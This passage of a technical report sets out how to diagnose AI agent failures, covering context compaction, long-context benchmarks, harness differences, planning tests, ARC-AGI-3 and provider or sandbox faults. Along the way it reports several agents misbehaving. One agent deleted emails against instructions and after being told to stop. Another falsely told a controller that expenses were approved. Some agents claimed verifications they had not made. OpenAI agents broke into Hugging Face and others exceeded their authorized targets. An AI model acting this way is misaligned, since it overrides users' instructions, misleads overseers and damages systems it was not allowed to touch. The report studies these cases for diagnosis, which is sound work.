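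Compaction can also remove a user's instructions. In February 2026, Summer Yue asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. In Yue's account, which Willison quotes on a weblog, compaction removed the instruction to wait. The agent then began clearing out old emails and continued after several messages telling it to stop.

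Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned this incident into an experiment. They gave the model gpt-oss-120b a simulated inbox and a similar instruction in 100 sessions. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 in which the instruction survived (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

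In a broader set of tests, compaction methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Most of these methods used small open models or no model at all, so a leading product might do better. GPT-5.4-mini kept as many as 98% in one setting but only 6.7% in another. Some of the test histories also joined unrelated conversations, where a summarizer might reasonably treat an early instruction as out of date. Joined conversations can't fully explain the losses, though, because no method kept more than 28.6% of the instructions in a set of unbroken coding sessions.

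On one set of tool-use histories, Wang and colleagues found that retention of instructions reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew toward 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so each one covered up to ten times as much. The researchers also built a tool that copies the user's constraints into a separate list and adds them back after compaction, which raised retention above 90%. But the list wouldn't include constraints from other sources, such as an exception in a supplier's contract.

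### When a summary reverses a decision

A summary can be wrong as well as incomplete. Woolford and Suzuki (*Wait...what was I doing?*, 2026) examined a coding session in which an agent had found a way to clean up copied text and planned to use it. They restarted the session many times from just before its first compaction and counted how often the agent carried on with its plan.

| Model | What the agent kept of the earlier session | Runs that continued with the plan |
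|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Everything | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | The default summary of the harness, Pi | 13 of 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | A shortened record with the agent's own messages word for word | 24 of 35 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Pi's default summary | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | A similar shortened record | 14 of 20 |

The original agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which Pi doesn't show to the summarizing model. Qwen flatly stated in 26 of its 35 default summaries that the approach was impossible. Some agents then claimed to have confirmed this false conclusion themselves. But several agents reexamined the code and rejected the conclusion of a strongly negative summary, so the wording alone did not determine the outcome.

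Woolford and Suzuki designed the shortened record themselves and chose this session because an agent had lost its plan in it. The experiment therefore shows how compaction can derail an agent, but not how often it does.

The shortened record came with a tool for searching the full history. Qwen agents used it 37 times across the 35 runs, but only eight searches were about the design or earlier decisions. Six of the eight returned the original plan, and five of those six agents followed it. The sixth had already settled on another approach before searching. A search tool can recover what compaction removed, but only if the agent searches for the relevant information early enough.

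### Longer material, same request

Agents also do worse with long material when all of it is still in the context. Studies of this in 2025 included NoLiMa, which made it harder to find a passage by matching words, and Chroma's "Context Rot", which examined how performance changes as inputs grow. Zeng and colleagues point out that most earlier tests either gave the model all the relevant text or let it find the text with a simple search. In LOCA-bench, an agent has to gather the material with tools over many steps.

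The benchmark keeps the request the same and enlarges the environment. In one task, an agent copies exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. The researchers can enlarge this environment by adding courses, announcements and messages. They measure length as the total number of tokens in the tool results an agent would need to read. Each of the 15 tasks has five versions at each length. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded.

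| Model | Context window | 8K tokens | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

Truncation may have contributed to Opus 4.5's decline, but it can't explain Gemini's. With 128,000 tokens of material, Gemini's average run used about 101,000 tokens, a tenth of its context window, yet Gemini succeeded only a third as often as it did with 8,000 tokens.

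That average is also less than the amount of material, so many runs probably ended before the model had read everything. Zeng and colleagues found that most models stopped making more tool calls once the material passed 96,000 tokens, although there was more to read. In one run, the agent fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no match and stopped. In another, the agent correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

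The scores reflect both the length of the context and the amount of work. A larger environment can contain more exams to enter as well as more text to ignore, and every extra exam is another chance to make a mistake. Isolating the effect of length would require adding only irrelevant text.

Putting less material in the context window can help. At 128,000 tokens, letting the models write code that called the tools and returned only the processed result raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and Gemini's from 21.3% to 30.7%. Compaction changed each model's score by less than three points, lowering GPT-5.2's and raising Gemini's.

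Agents can fail to follow a document even when it is much shorter than the context window. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 65 office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, with a median length of about 15,000 tokens. An attempt passed only if it met every requirement. As of July 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 23.5%. The harness didn't truncate the handbooks and never needed to compact the conversation, so any rule an agent had read was still in its input.

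In one of these tasks, expenses over $5,000 needed a manager's approval. A junior analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted the approval but mistook the analyst for the company's financial controller and cleared the expense. It told the real controller that every large item had documented approval.

Panavas and colleagues conclude that a handbook's influence fades as an agent reads more and makes more tool calls. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't test the same rules in a shorter setting. The agents might have broken some of the rules even if the handbook had been one page long. Neither this test nor LOCA-bench covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which may do better.

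### The same long tasks in different harnesses

The harness can matter more than the model on long tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran LOCA-bench at 256,000 tokens with four newer models in four harnesses, and attempted each of the 75 tasks four times.

| Model | DeepAgents | Pi | OpenCode | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 24.0% | 12.7% | 21.0% | 87.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 8.3% | 34.3% | 27.7% | 54.0% |
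| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.7% | 29.0% | 31.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8.7% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 36.3% |

MiniMax M3 succeeded in 21.0% of attempts in OpenCode and 87.0% in Codex CLI. A firm that tested it only in OpenCode might have concluded that the model couldn't handle so much material.

Crashes and time limits don't explain MiniMax's gap, since about 98% of its runs ended normally in both harnesses. They may explain part of Kimi's, because 120 of its 300 attempts in OpenCode timed out. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a longer time limit closed a 20-point gap between harnesses for GPT-5.4 on another benchmark.

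MiniMax used 14.6 million tokens per attempt in OpenCode but only 3.1 million in Codex CLI. The higher total could come from more model calls, longer inputs or both. Codex CLI might shorten tool results, summarize at a better moment, or lead the model to process data with code, which helped other models in the original LOCA-bench experiments. Zhang and colleagues compared complete harnesses without testing these features separately, so their study doesn't isolate the cause. A useful next test would change only one feature of OpenCode, such as how much of each tool result it keeps.

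None of the four models passed more than 31% of attempts in OpenCode, so moving MiniMax to a different harness raised its pass rate far more than replacing it with another model in OpenCode would have. On this evidence, most of MiniMax's extra failures in OpenCode look like product failures.

### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that models continue to express high confidence as they lose access to earlier parts of a conversation. If so, users can't rely on an agent's expressed confidence to tell when it has lost track of its material. Few studies measure confidence and accuracy together as inputs grow. The paper surveyed the technical reports for major model releases after GPT-4 and found none that compared the model's confidence with its correctness.

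Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. If longer material makes a task harder, overconfidence might grow with length, but that would need a direct test. A firm could ask an agent how likely it is to be right at several lengths and compare the answers with its actual accuracy. Suppose the agent reports 90% at both 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, but is right 90% of the time at the shorter length and 40% at the longer one. Its overconfidence has grown from zero to 50 percentage points.

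Woolford and Suzuki describe an agent that misjudged how much context it had recovered after compaction. It retrieved its earlier searches and file readings but not the conclusions it had drawn from them. It then wrote, "Now I have the complete context", and built something other than what it had planned.

### Tracing the lost clause

For the cleaning contract, the investigator should start by checking the harness's log for the exact input to the model call that produced the letter. If that input contained a summary with "30 days' notice" and no mention of the first year, the model couldn't have applied the exception without opening the contract again.

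The next step is to look for the clause in earlier inputs. If it never appeared, either the file reader left it out, which suggests a product failure, or the agent never found it. If the agent gave up after searching for "cancel", that suggests a model failure, although a better search tool might have found the clause.

If the full clause was in the input just before compaction and missing just after, the loss may still be a model failure. A model wrote the summary, and a different model might have kept the exception. Summaries vary from run to run, so the investigator should compact the same history several times. If the current model drops the exception in 14 of 20 summaries and another model drops it in only 2, changing the model would prevent most of these losses.

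The investigator should also try a product repair, for example by having the harness reopen the termination clause before the agent drafts a letter. If this repair works too, the problem is a joint failure. The harness can reopen the clause only because the contract still exists as a file. *SemaClaw* (2026) warns that compaction errors are silent and can't be undone once the original history is gone, so the harness should also save the full history.

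If the whole clause was in the input when the model wrote the letter, the investigator should repeat the request in a short prompt that contains the clause, any definitions it depends on and the contract's start date. The investigator should keep the model and its settings the same, and run both the original and the short prompt several times.

| Correct letters with the long input | Correct letters with the short prompt | Likely cause |
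|---|---|---|
| 9 of 20 | 19 of 20 | The length of the input, or something else in it |
| 9 of 20 | 10 of 20 | The model doesn't understand how to apply the clause |

The request has to stay the same because a direct question would make the test too easy. A model might correctly answer "What notice period applies in the first year?" and still fail to apply the exception when writing a letter. In the handbook tests, agents often cited the sections whose rules they had broken.

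If the agent succeeds with the short prompt, the long one may have failed because of its length, its content, or both. For example, the long input might include an email in which the cleaning company mentions 30 days' notice. To separate the two causes, the investigator can replace the invoices and emails with the same amount of unrelated text. If the letters are now correct, the problem was probably the conflicting information, and the firm could tell the agent that the contract takes precedence over emails. If they are still wrong, length is the likelier cause, and the firm could give the agent fewer documents at a time or repeat the clause just before the request.

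## Checking plans for open-ended work

Work is open-ended when the goal is underspecified, the steps are missing, and the agent has no signal for when to stop. For example, the manager of an online shop writes to an agent, "Returns of our kettles have gone up. Find out why and suggest what we should do." The manager doesn't say which months to compare, how much evidence would be convincing, or how much the shop can spend on a fix. The manager also lists no steps, and the agent will get no signal that it has found the true cause.

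Many jobs are open-ended in only some of these ways. Someone who asks for a proof of a particular theorem has stated the goal exactly and can have a program check the result, but can't list the steps.

### How a bad plan shows in a trace

Suppose the kettles leak because a new supplier makes the lids. The shop has 140 emails from customers who returned a kettle, and the agent's instructions cap the cost of any remedy at €5,000.

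| Failure | What the agent does | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| Missed requirement | It proposes a €20,000 recall | The €5,000 cap is in the model's input, but no later step takes it into account |
| Drift from the goal | It notices some late deliveries and ends up writing a report on couriers | A long series of calls about couriers, with no return to the question about kettles |
| Repeating a failed approach | It searches the emails for "faulty", "defective" and "malfunction", but customers wrote "leaks" | Nearly identical calls with the same empty result |
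| Stopping too early | It reads 20 emails and blames the power cord | A closing message, with 120 emails unopened |

None of these patterns proves bad planning. Repeated calls can be sensible retries after a timeout, and an agent may drop a planned step because an earlier result made it pointless. If compaction removed the €5,000 cap, the agent lost a requirement for reasons unrelated to its plan. An investigator should write down the requirements and at least one workable approach before reading the trace, because an agent's own explanations can make a bad decision look reasonable.

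The order of the steps is weaker evidence. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but vary the order, and called for more stable planning. For the kettles, it makes no difference whether the agent reads the emails or the sales records first. The order matters only where one step depends on another, for instance if the agent drafts its proposal before reading either.

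### Separating the plan from its execution

A poor report on the kettles could come from a bad plan or from a good plan carried out badly. To find out which, the investigator can run two tests. In the first, the agent gets a correct plan to carry out: count returns by month, read all 140 emails, tally the complaints, and propose a remedy within the cap. In the second, the agent only writes a plan, and a reliable program carries it out exactly as written, with a person doing any step that needs judgment.

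| Agent carries out a correct plan | Program carries out the agent's plan | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | Planning |
| Fails | Succeeds | Execution |
| Fails | Fails | Both, or the tools and data |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Revising the plan during the work, or chance |

Each test needs several runs, and both can mislead. A supplied plan can reveal the answer, as "Compare complaints before and after the change of lid supplier" would, so it should contain steps but no conclusions. The second test puts agents that plan as they go at a disadvantage, because no plan written at the start can include a follow-up on leaking lids. The investigator can reduce this problem by letting the agent revise its plan after the program finishes each stage.

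### Execution can fail even with a perfect plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran a very simple version of the first test. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up their numbers, add them to a running total and report the result. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to execute.

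With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, but they had trouble when they also had to keep a running total.

Small errors add up over a long job even if the error rate is constant, but here the rate rose too. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had declined, presumably because of the longer input. When the researchers put wrong totals into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell in the largest models too, and it fell further as they added more errors. They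 counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, so inheriting a wrong number doesn't explain the decline. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning to continue a text in the most likely way, which after a record full of mistakes is to make another.

The effect largely disappeared in reasoning models on this task. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in their history were wrong as when they were all correct. This may be because their training taught them to aim for the right result, or because the harness removed their earlier reasoning from the input. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120. DeepSeek-V3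 and Kimi K2, which answered without reasoning first, could add up no more than six. These are all 2025 models, and current ones can probably do more.

It is harder to tell how often self-conditioning affects agents at work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on a set of text-based household tasks. But an agent may repeat a mistake because it keeps misunderstanding the task, not because it is copying its earlier errors. Only the controlled experiment could separate these causes, because it changed the history and kept everything else the same.

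The remedies had mixed results. Telling models to recheck their totals helped some of them early on, but the checking used up the context window and sometimes introduced new errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. This suits a task that keeps a running total, because the total is all the model needs from earlier turns, but an agent investigating kettle returns also needs a record of which explanations it has already ruled out.

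### Finding out the goal by exploring

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 small games that test whether an agent can work out a goal it hasn't been told. The agent gets a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells, and its possible actions are up to five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. It has to discover by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine rules from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game has people who can solve it, not that a typical person can finish them all.

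The score rewards learning quickly. If a good human player needed h actions to complete a level and the agent needed a, the agent's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with h/a capped at 1.15. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. An agent that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, so a low score can conceal a lot of finished games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

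In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An agent that matched the human baseline on the first level of every five-level game and completed no others would have scored 6.7%. So Opus 4.6 must have failed most of the introductory levels or needed several times as many actions as people did.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two slightly later models failed. The analysts wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare 160 replays with those strategies, and checked the findings by hand. In one game, Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth step that one key rotated a container and by its sixth step that another key poured paint. It never combined these into a plan to turn the container and then pour. In another game, it won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The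 second level required pushing objects, but the agent kept acting on a version of this false theory and never recovered.

The second case shows that a bad plan can produce good early results. An agent could read one email, correctly blame the kettle's lid by luck, and then use the same careless method to investigate toasters.

### When the harness makes a model look like a bad planner

Some of the failures on ARC-AGI-3 came from ARC Prize's harness, the software that ran the model. OpenAI found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could read its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the model's score on the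 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI had an interest in blaming the harness, but ARC Prize's own tests later showed large gaps too. ARC Prize now reports results in two set-ups. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The provider adapter uses each company's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations. In the table, the GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

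| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort. With the adapter, it was at least 96.7% at every effort setting. At maximum effort with the adapter, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

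A better model also made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the private games, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the standard harness. Since either a better harness or a better model raised the score a great deal, much of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent inability to plan was a joint failure of the model and the harness. An investigator who suspects a bad plan should therefore check whether the agent's earlier plans and conclusions were still in its input at the next step.

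Keeping the agent's reasoning can help in an unfamiliar game because the player needs the rules it has discovered. Showing less history helped in the experiment with running totals, but that task needed only one number. A harness can keep useful findings without keeping every failed attempt in full. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that survive when its context window fills up. The agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. Frieder credits many design choices together, so we can't tell from the score how much the files contributed.

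A harness designed around particular games can also make a model look better at planning than it is. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one such harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The provider adapters use general features that companies also build into their products, so scores obtained with them are better evidence of what a customer would get.

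Many cheaper models still can't play these games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists October scores of 2.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It doesn't specify the harness, so a better one might raise these scores. Still, a shop that runs its agent on a small model to save money shouldn't assume that the model can explore as well as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Whether planning is still the weak point

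The strongest agents can now find and follow a plan through long, hard problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Faisal notes that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. No one can supply the steps for an open problem, and a long proof fails if its plan is wrong. METR estimates that agents succeed half the time on software jobs that take people many hours.

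Results are weaker on broader computer work. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. On ShellBench's everyday errands, no model passed more than about two-thirds of attempts. The METR and Princeton findings on open-ended tasks, described earlier, are consistent with these results.

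These scores don't measure planning alone. An errand can fail because the agent misread an email or left out a source, and a failure on OSWorld can come from a misplaced click. To show that planning causes most of the failures, a researcher would have to give the agents correct plans and find that most of the failures disappear. The evidence does show that solving famous math problems doesn't guarantee reliable office work.

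ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the matter either. The agent has to work out the goal and the steps, but the game moves to the next level when the agent wins. An agent deciding whether it has read enough emails gets no such signal. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much real work.

### How much a dependable check explains

One explanation for the contrast is that success can be checked reliably in mathematics and much of software. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on correctness. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expects the model to do best in such fields and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

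During training, a check lets a company reward a model for correct results. During the work, the agent can use it to decide whether to continue, change its approach or stop. Afterwards, people can use it to discard failures, which can make a large difference. If an agent solves a problem in only 5% of independent attempts, 60 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one solution, and a proof checker will identify it. With the same success rate on kettle returns, the shop would get about 57 wrong reports and three right ones, with no quick way to tell them apart. A famous proof is therefore evidence that at least one attempt succeeded, but the reliability of unattended work depends on how often a single attempt succeeds.

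A check isn't enough by itself, though. ARC-AGI-3 signaled completed levels in both March and November, but the best score rose from 0.50% to 100% between those months, which must be due to better models and harnesses. It also matters whether the agent can use the check while it works. Terminal-Bench 3.0 ran its checking programs in a separate container, on files collected after the agent had finished, and the best agents passed only about a third of attempts. The agents could write their own tests, but those would cover only the requirements they had noticed.

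Fields with good checks also have other advantages. Companies have invested heavily in training models for programming, and the goal of proving a theorem is far more precise than a request in a manager's email. To measure the effect of the check alone, a researcher could create simulated shops with a known cause of product returns planted in the records. In half of the runs, the agent could submit up to three suspected causes to a program that outputs only "right" or "wrong". With the same model, harness and records in both halves, the difference in success would show how much the feedback helped. The first submissions would show how often the agent was right before receiving feedback.

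An agent can also satisfy a check by improper means. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, the company built a test of whether models exceed their authority when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. An investigator reading a trace should look for actions on systems that the request didn't cover, even if the final result is correct.

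The shop can add partial checks. Before the agent starts, the manager can list the requirements, including the €5,000 cap. The harness can reject a closing message until the agent has opened all 140 emails and addressed each requirement. These checks would catch many missed requirements and early stops, but not a report that identifies the wrong part as the cause. To test the cause, the shop could sell one batch of kettles with the old lids and see whether returns fall. That could take weeks, so a person should approve any expensive remedy in the meantime.

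## Ruling out faults in the service, the settings and the test

An agent can forget an instruction, choose the wrong tool or plan badly even when neither the model nor the team's code has changed. The company that serves the model may have introduced a bug, an update may have changed a setting, or the grader may be rejecting correct work. These faults are easy to mistake for model failures because switching models often makes them disappear. A team should therefore look for them before comparing models, starting with the checks that take only minutes.

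| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Did the intended model answer? | The model name logged with each reply, and the provider's status page |
| Did a setting change? | The harness version, reasoning effort and standing instructions, compared with the last good run |
| Did the sandbox have enough memory and time? | The sandbox's log of killed processes and timeouts |
| What could the agent reach? | Every folder, password and access key that it could read |
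| Could anyone have solved the task? | A run of a known correct solution in the same environment |
| Was the grader right? | A person's reading of the failed attempts |

A sandbox is the closed-off environment, often a software container, in which an agent's commands run.

### Whether the intended model answered

Requesting a particular model doesn't always determine which company's servers will run it. Koc and colleagues left one model-harness pair out of ShellBench because they couldn't control which company would serve the model. They also warn that a provider's current catalog doesn't verify what handled an earlier run. The harness should therefore log the model name and provider at the time of each call.

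The right model can also run on faulty servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how this happened to Claude in August and September 2025.

| Bug | What went wrong | Models affected | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for a context window of a million tokens | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; first fix on September 4 |
| Corrupted output | A speed optimization sometimes favored tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
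| Token selection | The servers sometimes lost the most probable next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; rolled back by September 12 |

The token-selection bug involved two faults. To produce each token, the servers calculate a probability for every candidate, discard the unlikely ones and draw one of the rest at random. The model runs across many chips, which have to produce the same ranking. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the chips could rank different tokens highest, and the servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic patched the symptom in December 2024. In August 2025 it fixed the precision problem and removed the patch, which had been hiding the second fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on details such as how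 many requests the server processed together and whether a debugging tool was on. The same prompt could therefore work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic gives the share of requests affected only for the routing bug. The bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

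An agent is more exposed to such a bug than someone who asks a single question, because it calls the model many times. The receipts task at the start of this report took eight calls. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, about 6% of attempts would include a bad call, and at 16% the figure would be 75%. In practice, a session that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so fewer attempts would have been affected, but each would have had many bad calls. One user could therefore have seen repeated failures while a colleague saw none.

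Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The problem also affected few requests at first. If 0.8% of the attempts on a benchmark reached the wrong servers and all of them failed as a result, the score would fall by at most 0.8 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that single-run scores on one coding benchmark vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run a researcher picks. Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read, and the three bugs had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

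A provider's status page is the quickest place to check, but a page that shows no incidents doesn't rule out a fault. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on September 12 that it had found the causes of its quality problems, 38 days after the routing bug began. Sending the same prompts to the same model by another route is a better check. On Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. A team that replaced Sonnet 4 with another model on August 31 might have seen an improvement and blamed Sonnet 4. If it had instead moved Sonnet 4 to Bedrock and seen the same improvement, it would have known that the servers were at fault.

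### Whether a setting changed

In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had gotten worse, but this time the servers were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Developers who called the models directly were unaffected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given only slightly worse results. Users disagreed, and most kept the new default even after Anthropic added notices about how to change it, so the company reversed the decision on April 7. How much lower effort hurts results depends on the model. On ShellBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5's pass rate was 48.9% at its highest effort and 35.1% at the middle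 setting, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only about one point.

A change on March 26 was harder to diagnose. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, which gives it a record of why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, Anthropic set the harness to delete the older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less information about its own decisions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

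Someone who read only the tool calls from such a session would probably blame poor planning, although the harness had caused the problem. The Claude Code bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of Anthropic staff's own sessions. They took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10. OpenAI found a similar loss of reasoning behind GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

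Finally, on April 16, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 words in its closing message. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions one at a time, and found that the word limits lowered scores on one test by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the limits on April 20.

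Willison (2026), a software developer, concluded that the models had not caused the problems. Anthropic changed only the product to fix all three, which supports this conclusion. But few companies publish accounts this detailed, so a team can't count on its supplier to explain a sudden decline.

A team can save the harness version, the effort setting and the full standing instructions with every trace, and rerun the same set of old tasks after each update. If the results get worse, the team can restore the earlier version or setting and see whether they recover. A small set will reveal only large changes, though. A fall from 16 passes to 13 on 20 tasks is well within normal variation.

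### Whether the sandbox had enough memory and time

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the sandbox.

The cause was how the sandboxes handled memory. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark recommended for each task, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard's sandboxes tolerated such spikes. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings, three of which appear here.

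| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Pass rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No difference beyond noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the limit prevented most of the crashes but hardly changed the pass rate, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. An out-of-memory error in a trace therefore doesn't prove that memory caused the failure. Removing the limit raised the pass rate by almost four more points but reduced errors by only 1.6, so the extra memory must also have let the agent solve tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out.

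In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some language models start by installing a large collection of data-analysis software. Under a tight memory limit, the sandbox runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other language models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. A team that tested only under the tight limit would conclude that the first group couldn't do the task. By the definitions used here, this is a joint failure, because either more memory or a language model that used less of it would prevent the failure.

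The effect is smaller on lighter work. On 227 problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench, with ten attempts at each, five times as much memory raised the pass rate by 1.54 percentage points. Anthropic recommends skepticism about leaderboard gaps under three points unless the testers used matching set-ups. A firm's own test sandbox should have the same limits as the one the agent will work in.

Time limits can matter even more. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code. An agent may have nearly finished by then, and 11.8% of the timed-out attempts passed on the work already done. When the researchers gave some agents up to 32 times as long, few attempts timed out except among the small models. The tasks that the agents still couldn't solve need another explanation.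 A team can check a single failed task the same way, by running it again with a generous time limit.

Some attempts end before they fairly test the agent. Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of their original attempts from this analysis because of crashed sandboxes, login errors, provider interruptions and similar faults. Counting those attempts as failures would have made every affected model look worse than it was.

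### What the agent could reach

An agent with too few permissions can look incompetent, like the one that couldn't open the folder containing a supplier's contract, while excess permissions can make a bad decision far more harmful. To check for both problems, a team should list everything the agent could reach, including access keys in files unrelated to its task.

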